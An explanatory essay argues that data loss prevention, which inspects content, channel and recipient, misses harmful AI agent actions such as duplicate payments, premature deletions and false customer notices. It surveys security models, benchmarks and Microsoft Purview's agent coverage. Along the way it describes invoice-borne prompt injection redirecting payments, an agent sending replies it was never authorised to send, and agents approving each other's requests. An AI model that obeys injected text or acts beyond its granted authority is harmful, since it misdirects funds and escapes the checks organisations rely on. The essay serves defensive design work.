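# Why data loss prevention misses harm caused by the actions of AI agents

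## How data loss prevention works and what an AI agent adds

Data loss prevention (DLP) consists of tools and policies that find an organisation's sensitive data and stop people or programs from disclosing it or sending it where it should not go. The data are typically payment card numbers, health records, national identity numbers and trade secrets. Organisations run DLP software on mail servers, laptops, web traffic and cloud storage, and it intervenes when a sensitive record is about to reach someone who should not have it.

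An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and calling tools, then using the results to decide what to do next. Enterprises want to move from systems that only produce text and images to systems that act, for instance by deploying code to production, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page of the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term the page now uses for AI.) An agent with that kind of access can do serious damage without any sensitive record leaving the organisation, such as by paying a supplier twice, deleting a storage volume or opening a firewall. Whether DLP could detect this depends on what it examines.

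### The official definition

The fullest definition of data loss prevention (DLP) is in the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the US government's most sensitive systems. It defines DLP as a system's ability to identify, monitor and protect data in three states. Data at rest is in storage, such as a database or file share. Data in motion is crossing a network. Data in use is open on an endpoint, such as a laptop, where someone might copy, print or paste it.

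The glossary also lists two methods that DLP tools use. Deep packet content inspection reads the contents of network traffic as well as its destination. Contextual analysis examines who started a transaction, which data object it involves, the medium, the timing and the recipient. DLP, by this definition, does more than search for words. But its stated purpose is to prevent the unauthorised "use and transmission" of information, and the context the tools analyse is that of data being sent somewhere.

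### From discovery to a block

A DLP programme starts with identifying sensitive data, well before anyone sends it. *Data Loss Prevention* (Liu and Kuhn, 2010), an early article from the US standards institute NIST, advised organisations to understand what sensitive data they hold, how they control it and how to prevent leaks. The CIS Controls, a widely used security checklist, require the first of these. As worded in the Controls Assessment Specification's *Deploy a Data Loss Prevention Solution*, an automated tool should identify all sensitive data the enterprise stores, processes or transmits, including data at a remote provider, and update an inventory of it.

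Next, a person or a program classifies the data, for example by marking one file as health records and another as a public brochure. The DLP software then looks for sensitive data in specified locations. For Microsoft Purview, a large commercial DLP product, Microsoft's *Learn about DLP* lists locations that include email, shared document sites, chat messages, Windows and macOS devices, on-premises file servers and other companies' cloud applications. Purview can also inspect what people send through a browser to outside AI services such as ChatGPT.

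At each location the software compares what it finds with a policy, which is a set of rules that pair conditions with actions. A rule might apply when someone shares an item outside the organisation and the item contains a certain type of data or carries a certain label. The software can then warn the user, block the sharing unless the user gives a written justification, or block it outright. It can also quarantine a stored file. By default it records the activities it monitors in an audit log, whatever the outcome.

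Microsoft advises administrators to run a new policy in simulation mode, which reports matches without acting on them, and to adjust the policy before enforcing it. The advice reflects an old difficulty with DLP, which is that rules can be so broad that they stop legitimate work or so narrow that they miss real leaks.

### How the software recognises sensitive data

That trade-off depends mostly on how the software detects sensitive data. The most common method is pattern matching. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* describes a pattern as a primary element, such as a nine-digit number, plus supporting evidence that must appear within a set number of characters of it. The software assigns higher confidence to a match when it finds more evidence nearby. Requiring high confidence produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases.

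Card numbers allow an extra test, because their last digit is a checksum. The test is the Luhn check, and it is short enough to do by hand. Take 4485 3647 3952 7352, a sample number that appears in a test command in Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting*:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. In left-to-right order the digits to double are 4, 8, 3, 4, 3, 5, 7 and 5, which become 8, 16, 6, 8, 6, 10, 14 and 10.
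2. Where doubling gives a two-digit result, add its digits together. The list is now 8, 7, 6, 8, 6, 1, 5 and 1, which sums to 42.
3. Add the digits left alone: 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 2, 3 and 2, which sum to 38.
4. The total is 80. It is a multiple of ten, so the number passes.

Changing the final 2 to a 3 makes the total 81, which fails. Exactly one final digit works for any fifteen leading digits, so the check rejects nine in ten random sixteen-digit strings. It cannot show that a bank issued a card with a number that passes.

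The detector described in Microsoft's *Credit card number* looks for 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn check. It reports high confidence only if it also finds supporting evidence within 300 characters, either an expiry date or a listed keyword. The keywords include "cvv2" and "mastercard", but also "transaction" and "reference number". An order number near one of these words could be reported as a card with high confidence if it has the form of a card number and passes the Luhn check.

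Exact data matching produces fewer false positives than pattern matching alone because it looks for an organisation's real values. An administrator prepares a table of values, such as customers' social security numbers, names and birth dates, runs them through a one-way hash function and uploads only the hashes. The software then hashes what it finds in a document and compares the results. According to Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types*, the table can have up to 100 million rows and be refreshed up to once a day. The software still needs an ordinary pattern to find each candidate before looking it up in the table.

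Document fingerprinting suits forms. The administrator uploads a blank patent application or personnel form, and the software stores a hash that represents its wording. It can then flag filled-in copies when a chosen share of the text, between 30% and 90%, matches. An exact-match setting detects only files whose text is identical to the original, so it would miss filled-in forms. Microsoft says fingerprinting doesn't detect password-protected files, files that contain only images, or files over 4 MB.

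A sensitivity label is a tag on a file or message that shows how confidential it is and which rules apply to it. An example set from Microsoft runs from Public and Internal up to Highly Confidential, with a separate label for Personal. A rule that relies on labels does not have to recognise the content, but it depends on a person or program having applied the right label. Trained classifiers cover material that contains no distinctive string to search for. An administrator supplies examples, hundreds of them according to Microsoft's *Learn about trainable classifiers*, and the classifier learns to identify that kind of document from the whole of its content.

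### One email, followed to the block

Suppose a billing clerk writes to an outside consultant and pastes in a table of twelve customers' card numbers with their expiry dates. The organisation has a rule: if a message to anyone outside contains five or more high-confidence card numbers, block it. (The threshold is in line with advice from Microsoft to pair high-confidence patterns with low counts, five to ten, and low-confidence patterns with counts of 20 or more.)

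The software reads the message text and finds twelve strings of digits of the right length for a card number. All twelve pass the Luhn check and have an expiry date nearby, so each counts as a high-confidence match. The software then compares the recipient's address with the organisation's domains and finds that the address is external. Because both conditions hold, the software blocks the message.

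What the clerk sees depends on the configuration. At Samuel Merritt University, which runs Purview, a notice above the draft names the type of data detected, gives the reason the message can't be sent immediately and offers a way to report a mistake, according to the university's guidance for staff, *Microsoft DLP Emailing of Sensitive Data*. The software also adds an entry to the audit log and may alert a security analyst. If the clerk had sent the same table to a colleague, the email would have gone through because the second condition would not have been met.

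DLP works as intended here, partly because the clerk is involved. A warning is useful if a person reads it, and allowing an override with a justification makes sense if someone will be accountable for the justification. Microsoft similarly tells customers that success depends on training users as well as tuning policies.

### The agent's loop

An AI agent can act in the clerk's place. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In his description, the model can only request an action. Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then requests the next step. Each request is a tool call, a structured message containing a named operation and its arguments.

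An agent might be given the task of paying the invoices due this week. The model's first tool call requests a list of unpaid invoices from the accounting system, and the harness returns it. The second looks up a supplier's bank details. Neither call changes anything. The third creates a payment, with a payee and an amount as arguments. This call is an action, meaning a tool call that changes something outside the agent. The loop continues until no invoices remain or the agent reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

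The model learns what has happened in the world from the results it gets back. The AI company Anthropic calls these results "ground truth" in a passage that Willison quotes approvingly in *Building effective agents*. The phrase slightly overstates how reliable they are. If the payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the result will look like a failure, and a model that reasonably tries again will pay the supplier twice.

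An agent also needs credentials to use the accounting system. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for discovering and calling outside services. The protocol relies mainly on OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens that grant permission to use a service. A token may represent the agent or a person it is acting for. Either way, a system that checks only the token will accept any operation the token permits, whether or not the operation is sensible.

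How much a token should permit is unsettled. Booth and colleagues asked for public comment on how to give an agent "least privilege", the minimum access its task requires, when nobody can fully predict at deployment what the task will require. They also asked for comment on how to tie an agent's identity to that of the human who approves its actions. NCCoE has since published a summary of the replies and is still inviting more.

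An attacker can also cause harm through prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the agent. In the indirect form, the attacker puts it in a web page, email or file that the agent will open while working. For example, an invoice could contain an instruction to send this and all later payments to a new account. A human bookkeeper might well be suspicious, but a model receives the user's task and the invoice's wording as text in the same conversation, and may follow the invoice instead of the user. The attacker needs no password, because the agent already has a valid token. Booth and colleagues ask what could prevent injections and, separately, what could limit the damage after one succeeds, which suggests that they do not expect to prevent every injection.

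### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally classify harm to information by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without authorisation, and availability means that authorised people can use it when they need it. The US government's definition of cybersecurity, reproduced in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017), includes all three, along with authentication and nonrepudiation (the assurance that a party cannot later deny what it did).

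DLP was built to protect confidentiality. ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains, reflects this purpose. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Loss Prevention* (2021) lists the techniques that DLP helps against. All of them involve either collecting data from a machine or exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation, whether over the web, onto a USB stick or into another cloud account. The list does not include destroying data, tampering with it or committing fraud. The companion entry for industrial systems, MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Loss Prevention* (2020), recommends DLP "to protect the confidentiality of information" about a plant's operations.

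An agent's mistakes can be failures of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Deleting a volume is a failure of both availability and integrity. Changing a firewall rule that the agent shouldn't have changed is an integrity failure, and may lead to a confidentiality failure if someone later gets in through the gap. A double payment fits these categories less well, because the ledger may record both payments accurately even though the money is gone.

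The name "data loss prevention" is somewhat confusing because in ordinary speech a deleted file is lost data. NIST defines *data loss* only as the exposure of sensitive information, through theft or leakage. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, a compilation of government definitions, gives that definition and a second one that includes accidentally deleting data or forgetting where it is stored. The glossary's definition of data loss prevention, adapted from Liu and Kuhn, covers only procedures and mechanisms "to stop sensitive data from leaving a security boundary". If an agent wiped a customer database by mistake, it would cause data loss in the second sense, but no sensitive data would have left the security boundary.

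## Why inspecting content does not reveal a harmful action

An agent that wipes a database sends no data out, so DLP software does not react. The harder case is an agent whose calls contain sensitive data that the software can inspect, but cause harm for a reason unrelated to that data.

### What the verdict depends on, and what the harm depends on

A DLP verdict is, to a first approximation, a function of three things:

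*verdict = g(content, channel, recipient)*

Content includes whatever the software can find in an item, such as a card number, a sensitivity label or a match with a fingerprint. The channel is the route the item takes, and the recipient is whoever would get it. Whether a tool call does harm is a function of different things:

*harm = f(action, state, authority, task)*

The action is the operation and its arguments. The state is the condition of the target system when the call arrives, such as whether the ledger already shows an invoice as paid. Authority is what the actor is allowed to do, and the task is what somebody asked the agent to achieve.

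If two calls have the same content, channel and recipient but only one is harmful, g gives both the same verdict because its inputs are the same, and that verdict is wrong for one of them. If g allows both calls, the harmful one runs, and if it blocks both, it refuses a legitimate action, which is called a false denial. A better pattern or classifier would not help, because it would still have the same inputs for both calls.

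Imagine four payments that an agent makes correctly and then repeats by mistake, eight calls in all. A rule that blocks the four repeats also blocks the four originals. A rule that blocked half of all calls at random would stop, on average, two of each. On matched pairs, then, the share of harmful calls that a rule catches equals the share of legitimate calls that it refuses. (The argument doesn't cover harmful actions that have no harmless twin, and content rules can do well on those.)

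Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, make a similar distinction about safety training, which teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. They argue that harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a filter can in principle learn to recognise it from the text alone. But the call `delete_user(7731)` contains nothing harmful. It does harm if the deletion exceeds the authority the user granted, or if the instruction came from an untrusted document, and neither fact appears in the call. They conclude that no function of the output can decide whether an action is harmful.

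They also claim that the model never has this information, which seems too strong. In the account-deletion test they cite, the model without special training refused the request, so the surrounding text must have contained some reason to refuse. A DLP rule that reads only the call has less information than the model had. Authority alone is also not quite enough. An agent with standing permission to pay suppliers may act within that permission both times it pays the same invoice, which is why f includes the state.

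Other recent definitions include more context. In *ToolSafe* (2026), the safety of a proposed tool call depends on the call itself, the earlier steps, the user's request and the tool's specification. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, add the agent's memory, the state of outside systems, the list of authenticated sources and a map of who may access what. In their example, the same instruction to delete the file with ID 13 is routine cleanup in one context and destruction of data in another.

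Siu and colleagues require four properties of a secure action. The agent must be pursuing an authorised objective, the individual action must serve that objective, the instructions must come from an authorised source (with an exception for outside content that serves the task, such as a recipe), and information must flow only where permissions allow. DLP addresses only the last of these.

Even this framework can miss double payments. Its test of whether an action serves the objective is based on the action, the objective and the agent's own earlier steps, but not the state of outside systems. If a colleague had already paid the invoice by hand and the agent never checked the ledger, the agent's duplicate payment could pass the test.

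### Three pairs of identical calls

The examples below assume the best case for DLP, in which the software can read every argument of every tool call. Many installations could not do this.

The first call pays an invoice:

```
create_payment(
  payee="Harrow Print Ltd",
  account="GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32",
  amount=4180.00,
  currency="GBP",
  reference="INV-2291")
```

The first time the agent makes this call, the invoice is due and the call pays the supplier. The confirmation goes missing, and nine minutes later the agent makes the call again. A DLP rule that looks for bank account numbers matches `account` both times, with the same confidence, because the number is genuine both times. If the rule blocks the calls, the supplier never gets paid, and an administrator will soon exempt the accounting system. After that, both payments go through. The calls might differ in a timestamp or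 request number, but that doesn't identify the second as a repeat, because any two calls differ in this way.

The second call deletes a storage volume:

```
delete_volume(
  volume_id="vol-7c21",
  region="eu-west-1")
```

Deleting a storage volume is routine cleanup after its data has been migrated, but destroys the only copy if done before the migration. A DLP rule would match nothing in either case, because the call contains an identifier and a region but no sensitive data. Looking up the volume's sensitivity label wouldn't distinguish the cases either, since the volume could be Highly Confidential in both. Deleting it even helps confidentiality, because a deleted volume can't be leaked.

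The third call sends a notice to a customer:

```
send_email(
  to="r.okafor@example.com",
  subject="Your cancellation",
  body="As you asked, we have cancelled policy
        HX-40118. Cover ends on 31 December.")
```

The agent could send this wording to the same customer, Okafor, in two different situations. In one, Okafor wrote in to cancel. In the other, Okafor asked what cancelling would cost and the agent misread the question. A DLP rule might match the policy number and the outside address, but it would match them equally in both cases. Okafor is entitled to see the policy number, so there is no leak to find. The harm in the second case is that the message is false and Okafor may act on it, perhaps by buying a second policy.

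None of the three requires an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) makes the general point that an action can be dangerous even when every input to the agent was trustworthy. Screening the agent's inputs for prompt injection would find nothing wrong in the lost confirmation or in Okafor's question.

### An experiment with matched pairs

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on much the same argument. It pairs each of 100 risky office workflows with a compliant version that ends in the same action. The risky version differs in an earlier step. For instance, an approval may be missing, or restricted material may have entered a draft.

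A language model that received the full final action, including its arguments, and the applicable policy detected 9% of the violations. When it also received the earlier steps and the business context, such as approval records and access settings, it detected 96% and passed 94% of the matching compliant cases. Four other models gave similar results, detecting 7% to 13% of the violations without the added context and 88% to 97% with it.

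A keyword filter, the guardrail in the experiment closest to a DLP pattern, left all the state-dependent violations in place, as did a set of rules applied to each step. Rules that could read all the earlier steps still left 92%, apparently because they could not work out from the log whether, say, a required approval existed. The best guardrail tested, which reasons about the whole sequence, left 39%.

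Cong and colleagues kept a case in the main set only if no single action revealed the violation. This more or less guaranteed a low score for the content check, so the 9% is not an estimate of how much such a check would catch in ordinary use. The 96% also somewhat overstates what a real company could expect, because the model received the relevant records ready to use, while a company would have to connect the systems that hold them. The more informative result is the failure of the rules that had the history but did not reconstruct the state.

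In a second part of the study, which is closer to practice, Cong and colleagues audited a marketing agent at an online retailer for four weeks. Checking with the reconstructed state detected 49 percentage points more of the violations than checking the final action alone. However, their representative case is a leak, in which the agent was to send an outside marketing platform a campaign draft that contained internal pricing. DLP software that opened the draft and recognised the pricing might have stopped it. The benchmark therefore mixes harms that DLP exists to prevent with harms it can't detect, so counting all 49 points against DLP would be a mistake.

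Models trained to detect unsafe messages also perform poorly on records of what agents did, according to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026). The paper distinguishes harmful content, which a request or action expresses directly, from unsafe tool use, where the action does not fit the tool, the authorisation or the source of the instruction.

### Giving DLP more context

A DLP specialist could fairly object that *g* is too narrow. The official definition of DLP already includes contextual analysis, and administrators can in principle write rules about the arguments of a tool call. Such rules would prevent some serious accidents.

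Rules that check a call's arguments work best as fixed bans, such as "never open the remote-login port to the whole internet" or "never delete a volume whose name starts with prod", because those actions are nearly always wrong for this agent. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) compares deleting a temporary file with deleting a configuration file as a case where the harm depends on context as well as content. If the two kinds of file are in different folders, though, a simple rule can tell them apart by the path in the call.

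Lists of known recipients are useful too. If an invoice contains an injected instruction to pay a new account, a rule that allows payments only to approved suppliers' accounts will block the payment. The rule will also block legitimate payments when a supplier changes banks and nobody has updated the list.

The double payment shows the limits of this approach. An administrator could block any payment identical to one made in the past 24 hours. This rule would stop a repeat made nine minutes after the first payment, but it would also block the second of two equal instalments due on the same day. It would miss the repeat if a bookkeeper had made the first payment through the bank's website, because that payment would not appear in the agent's calls.

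Exact data matching looks more promising, but it can miss duplicates of recent payments. An administrator could upload a table of paid invoice numbers and block any payment that cites one, but the software checks the last uploaded copy of the table, not the ledger. The rule would catch an invoice that someone paid last week but miss one that the agent paid nine minutes ago, unless somebody had uploaded a new table in between. Retries after a lost confirmation tend to come quickly, so the table may not yet include the first payment.

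The rule could query the ledger at the moment of payment. That would work, but the check would then depend on live business state and decide whether this actor may perform this operation on this record now. That decision is authorisation, even if the product making it is called DLP. Its accuracy would come from the ledger, with pattern matching contributing almost nothing.

In the other two pairs, a rule also needs information that the content of the action doesn't contain. A ban on deleting volumes would block the cleanup after the migration, so a useful rule has to check whether a verified copy exists. A rule for the cancellation notice has to check the customer's record, and that record must be correct. If the agent misread the question and then entered a cancellation in the customer database, a rule that checks only the database will approve the notice, so the rule would also have to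 check what Okafor wrote.

Giving a DLP system the agent's task is harder than giving it the state. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares agents with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can request a fixed set of permissions when someone installs it. An agent's user describes a new task in ordinary language each time, and the task may change along the way, so the permissions ought to change with it. Reliably translating such a description into enforceable rules remains an open research problem. A DLP administrator who writes rules in advance faces the same problem with less information about the task.

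*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes an agent that a user authorises to summarise emails, but which starts to write and send replies. Each reply could be polite, accurate and free of sensitive data, so a rule that checks message content would not block it. Blocking all outgoing email would stop the replies, but it would also disable agents that are supposed to send email.

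### Harmful actions that DLP does catch

Some actions are harmful because of what they disclose, and for these *g* has about the right inputs. If the agent attaches a spreadsheet of other customers' card numbers to Okafor's notice, the content and the recipient are enough to identify the message as harmful. The rule that stopped the billing clerk's email would stop this one too, whether the agent had picked the wrong file, misunderstood its task or obeyed an injected instruction. Not depending on the cause is an advantage over controls that have to reconstruct why the agent acted.

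Leaks are also a large part of the published record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real agents and classes all of them as failures to control the flow of information, though many involved other failures too. This is decent evidence that an organisation should keep using DLP when it introduces agents. However, the selection leans towards outside attackers, who usually want data, so it is a poor guide to how often agents pay twice or delete the wrong thing.

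DLP misses even some disclosures. In one of the eleven attacks, a coding agent read secret keys from a file and leaked them through the network lookup triggered by a harmless-looking `ping` command, which few people would think to inspect. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that mentions one user's grocery budget to another user. A budget is just a number, with no pattern to mark it as private, so only its origin shows that it is.

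Labels that follow the data can help. Fokou's design attaches a sensitivity label to whatever the agent reads and carries the label through later tool calls, so a check can connect an outgoing request with a credential file the agent opened several steps earlier. But a language model mixes everything it has read. Once an agent has opened a confidential file, it is hard to tell which of its later sentences draw on that file, and a cautious system may end up labelling all of them. A label also describes only how secret the data are, so the agent could still delete the volume in the second example too early even if the volume were labelled perfectly.

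### Secrecy, integrity and the older theory

Computer security researchers worked through a version of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, beginning with secrecy. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) defined a security compromise as unauthorised access to information, meaning access by someone without the right clearance or without a need to know. The work was for the US military, which sorts documents into levels such as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

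The resulting model has two main rules, which Rushby (1986) restates in modern notation in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*. The simple security property lets a user read an object only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the object's classification. The \*-property (pronounced "star-property") lets an untrusted program alter an object only if the object's classification is at least as high as the program's current security level. Without this second rule, a program could read a secret file and copy its contents into a public one.

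In a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) added a current working level and exempted trusted programs from the \*-property, provided that someone first shows they will not leak information. Like this model, DLP labels data, assigns levels to recipients, and forbids moving information from a more protected place to a less protected one.

The model has an odd consequence. Under these two rules an untrusted program working at the lowest level may alter a Top Secret file, as long as it cannot read it. The model even has a name for this kind of access, "append". Nothing leaks, so the rules have no objection. (A separate list of permissions could still forbid it.)

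In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba wrote that security had until then meant controlling who may see information, and he proposed controlling who may modify it as well. His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many people need to read it for unimportant purposes, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it but almost nobody should be able to change it, and no single secrecy level can express both requirements.

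Biba therefore gave programs and data a second set of levels, for integrity. His "strict integrity" policy turns the secrecy rules upside down:

| Model | A program may read an object if | A program may alter an object if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (secrecy levels) | the program's level is at least the object's | the object's level is at least the program's |
| Biba, strict integrity (integrity levels) | the object's level is at least the program's | the program's level is at least the object's |

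The first integrity rule keeps a trusted program from relying on untrustworthy material. The second keeps an untrustworthy program from changing important data.

Another of Biba's policies, the "low-water mark", fits agents well. A program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and it can then alter only objects at or below that level. An agent that opened a stranger's email could no longer make payments, whether or not the email contained an injection. Biba called this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of objects it needs and must start again to regain access. An accounts agent, for example, would lose the ability to make payments whenever it read a supplier's invoice.

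Biba's levels would not have prevented the double payment, because the accounts agent and the ledger each have the same integrity level for both payments. The 1977 report addressed malicious interference from outside a system and left errors within a trusted program to program verification. An agent's misreading of a lost confirmation is an error within a trusted program.

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a paper comparing military and commercial security policies. They argued that businesses worry less about disclosure than about fraud and error, which businesses had dealt with through accounting practice long before computers. Professional societies and US government bodies sponsored a meeting in response to the paper that October, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information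 Systems*.

One of the two practices on which Clark and Wilson built their model is the well-formed transaction, which lets users change important data only through approved procedures that take the data from one valid state to another. The classic case is double-entry bookkeeping, where every entry in one account needs a balancing entry elsewhere. Each permission in the model links a user, a procedure and the data that the user may change with that procedure. A separate procedure checks that the data are valid to begin with, much as an auditor compares the books with the stock in the warehouse.

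By this standard, `create_payment` is a badly designed tool because it lets the caller make any payment. A better version would take only an invoice number. It would look up the payee and amount, refuse if the invoice was not open, and otherwise pay it and mark it as paid. The agent's second call would then fail without anyone having to judge whether it looked suspicious. Likewise, deleting the old volume could be the last step of the migration procedure, available only after the copy had passed a check. The cancellation notice could go out only through the procedure that records a customer's request.

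If one person can add a supplier, enter its invoice and pay it, every transaction can be well-formed even though the supplier is fictitious. The second practice, separation of duties, therefore bars whoever proposes a sensitive operation from also approving it. Clark and Wilson assumed that the separate parties would be people, who would have to conspire to defeat the rule. Jing applies the rule to agents and cites an industry analysis, which notes that a human cannot approve their own request but agents can, "by routing through each other". Two agents that run on the same model and read the same misleading invoice may well make the same mistake without conspiring.

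## What enterprise security products now check when an agent acts

Security software vendors have spent the past year extending their products to AI agents. Microsoft is a useful example because it publishes which kinds of interaction many of its controls cover. Its Purview suite includes the DLP software described earlier, audit logs, and tools for spotting risky insiders. Its Defender suite looks for attacks and can now check some tool calls before they run.

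### What Purview records and what it can block

Agent 365 is Microsoft's platform for registering and managing agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in it between its launch in May 2026 and mid-November. Purview's protections for these agents also became generally available in May, according to Microsoft's release notes.

For Agent 365, Microsoft distinguishes four kinds of interaction: human to agent, agent to human, agent to tool, and agent to agent. The audit log covers all four, but DLP covers only interactions between humans and agents, in either direction, and only in Teams, email, and OneDrive or SharePoint. DLP can block these interactions or just record them.

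Suppose the accounts agent from the earlier example runs on Agent 365 and pays invoice INV-2291 twice. Both payments are agent-to-tool interactions, so the audit log covers them but DLP does not. The same is true of the deletion of the storage volume. The mistaken cancellation notice is an email to a person, so DLP can inspect it, but would probably let it through because Okafor is entitled to see everything in it. The best case assumed earlier, in which DLP reads every argument of every tool call, therefore overstates what DLP inspects in this product.

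An audit record can help an investigator work out what happened, but it doesn't stop a second payment. In November 2025 Microsoft described Purview's DLP controls as "extended to agent actions". The documentation supports that claim for messages and shared files, but not for payments, deletions or changes to settings.

### New agents, silent blocks and missing labels

Creating an Agent 365 instance automatically turns on auditing, detection of sensitive data in prompts and responses, and assessments against AI regulations. According to Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types*, an administrator has to add the instance to every other kind of policy, including DLP. An agent can run for months without DLP coverage, and the system will not alert anyone.

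This gap is less likely to affect new employees because they usually join groups that existing policies already cover. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* explains that nothing equivalent happens for a new agent. An administrator can save some work by applying a DLP policy to a security group that contains agents, but somebody still has to add each new agent to the group.

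Blocking an agent's action can also cause errors in its later steps. When DLP stopped the billing clerk's email, the clerk saw a notice and could fix the message. An Agent 365 instance gets no notice that DLP has blocked it, so Microsoft tells the agent's owner to monitor the policy and understand its effect on later steps. For example, DLP might block an agent's email to a customer about an account change because the email contains a card number. If the agent then records that the customer has been told, the customer database is wrong, even though DLP prevented a leak.

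New content from Agent 365 does not inherit the sensitivity labels of its source files. If an agent summarises a Highly Confidential report, the summary starts out unlabelled and unencrypted, and a DLP rule that relies on labels will miss it. A rule that looks for card numbers could still match if the summary repeats them. According to Microsoft, new Word and PowerPoint content does inherit the highest-priority label when it comes from agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for making agents.

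Agent 365 is stricter about what an agent may read. An agent instance can open a file only if somebody has explicitly shared the file with it. If a label encrypts the file, the label must also grant that instance the right to view and extract the contents, and a grant to everyone in the organisation is not enough. These rules reduce how much an agent can leak but have little effect on what it can do with a payment tool.

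### Coverage by type of agent

Purview's coverage of other agents depends on the application they belong to. The table adapts the coverage matrix in *Map Purview capabilities to agent types*. "Insider risk" means Insider Risk Management, which looks for risky patterns of behaviour.

| Agent type | Microsoft's rating | Labels and DLP | Insider risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Full | Yes | Yes |
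| Entra-registered agents | Full | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot Studio | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Channel Agent in Teams | Partial | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Limited | No | Yes |
| Security Copilot | Limited | No | No |
| Copilot in Fabric | Limited | No | No |
| Microsoft Facilitator | Limited | No | No |
| Anthropic Claude (Enterprise) | None | No | No |

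Entra is Microsoft's identity service. The ratings are for information protection, so "Full" does not mean that DLP checks everything an agent does. Microsoft says Agent 365 supports all Purview capabilities, but DLP for Agent 365 does not cover tool calls. Where an agent has no DLP support, the advice is to document the limitation, rely mainly on detection and accept the remaining risk.

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced that agents from other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Salesforce, would receive their own Entra identities, with the rollout due to finish in December. Security teams can then tell such an agent apart from a person and revoke its access. This is an improvement, but it controls the agent's access as a whole, not its individual actions.

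### Prompt checks

Several newer DLP controls inspect the prompt that someone submits to a model. Cloud Wars reported that one such control stops Copilot from responding, consulting internal data or searching the web if a prompt contains sensitive data, and that it also applies to agents built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft describes another control that can keep Copilot Studio agents from processing SharePoint files with a particular sensitivity label.

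By November 2026 the Copilot policies also covered Cowork, an assistant that carries out tasks, according to Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a monthly summary by the Purview specialist Albert Hoitingh. The policies did not yet cover files attached to prompts, and Hoitingh wrote in a December edition, Information security and compliance's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), that those files would remain unscanned until a preview that Microsoft had announced. Most of the features announced at Ignite are due to enter preview in January 2027.

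Microsoft Foundry, a platform on which developers build AI applications, has its own check that runs on each prompt as someone submits it. Microsoft (2026) told customers in a May notice that, to use the check, an administrator has to connect Purview to Foundry, create a DLP policy and pay according to use. The notice listed general availability for June 2026, but Microsoft revised the timeline on 17 June.

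A prompt check can stop an employee from giving card numbers to a model that shouldn't have them. It is less useful against harmful actions, because the prompt that leads to one may be ordinary. "Pay the invoices due this week" contains no sensitive data, but the agent might pay each invoice twice. A prompt that includes a supplier's bank details might also fail the check even though the resulting payment would be correct.

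Microsoft planned to integrate the Purview SDK, a software kit, into its Agent Framework. Microsoft says the integration would let developers who build agents from scratch check prompts and responses against DLP policies as the agents run. The roadmap entry, *Purview SDK embedded in Agent Framework SDK*, gave September 2026 as the date for general availability, but on 19 October Microsoft paused the rollout without giving a reason or a new date. Even if the rollout resumes, developers will have to add the checks to each agent.

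### The Copilot fault of early 2026

DLP can also fail at the job it was designed for. In January 2026 Microsoft identified a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat that let the assistant summarise confidential emails despite labels and DLP policies meant to prevent this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that the fault affected messages in the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox, and that Microsoft had deployed a fix. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributed the fault to a code error.

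Here DLP had all the information it needed, because the emails were labeled correctly and the rule barred Copilot from processing them. The software failed to apply the rule, and correcting the code solved the problem. A similar fix would not address the double payment, which involves no bug in DLP.

### Insider-risk tools for agents

Insider Risk Management may suit agents better than DLP because it analyses behaviour over time. Microsoft began a public preview of the version for agents in December 2025 and scheduled general availability for June and July 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). Customers need a Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 subscription to use it. The agent-specific indicators include unauthorised data access and unusual activity.

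Most of the documented risks still concern information. Microsoft gives data exfiltration as an example of an event that can trigger a policy. The accompanying overview page groups risky activities into oversharing, exfiltration and unethical behaviour. An agent that suddenly deleted a hundred volumes might well count as unusual, but one extra payment by an accounts agent that makes 40 a day would not stand out much.

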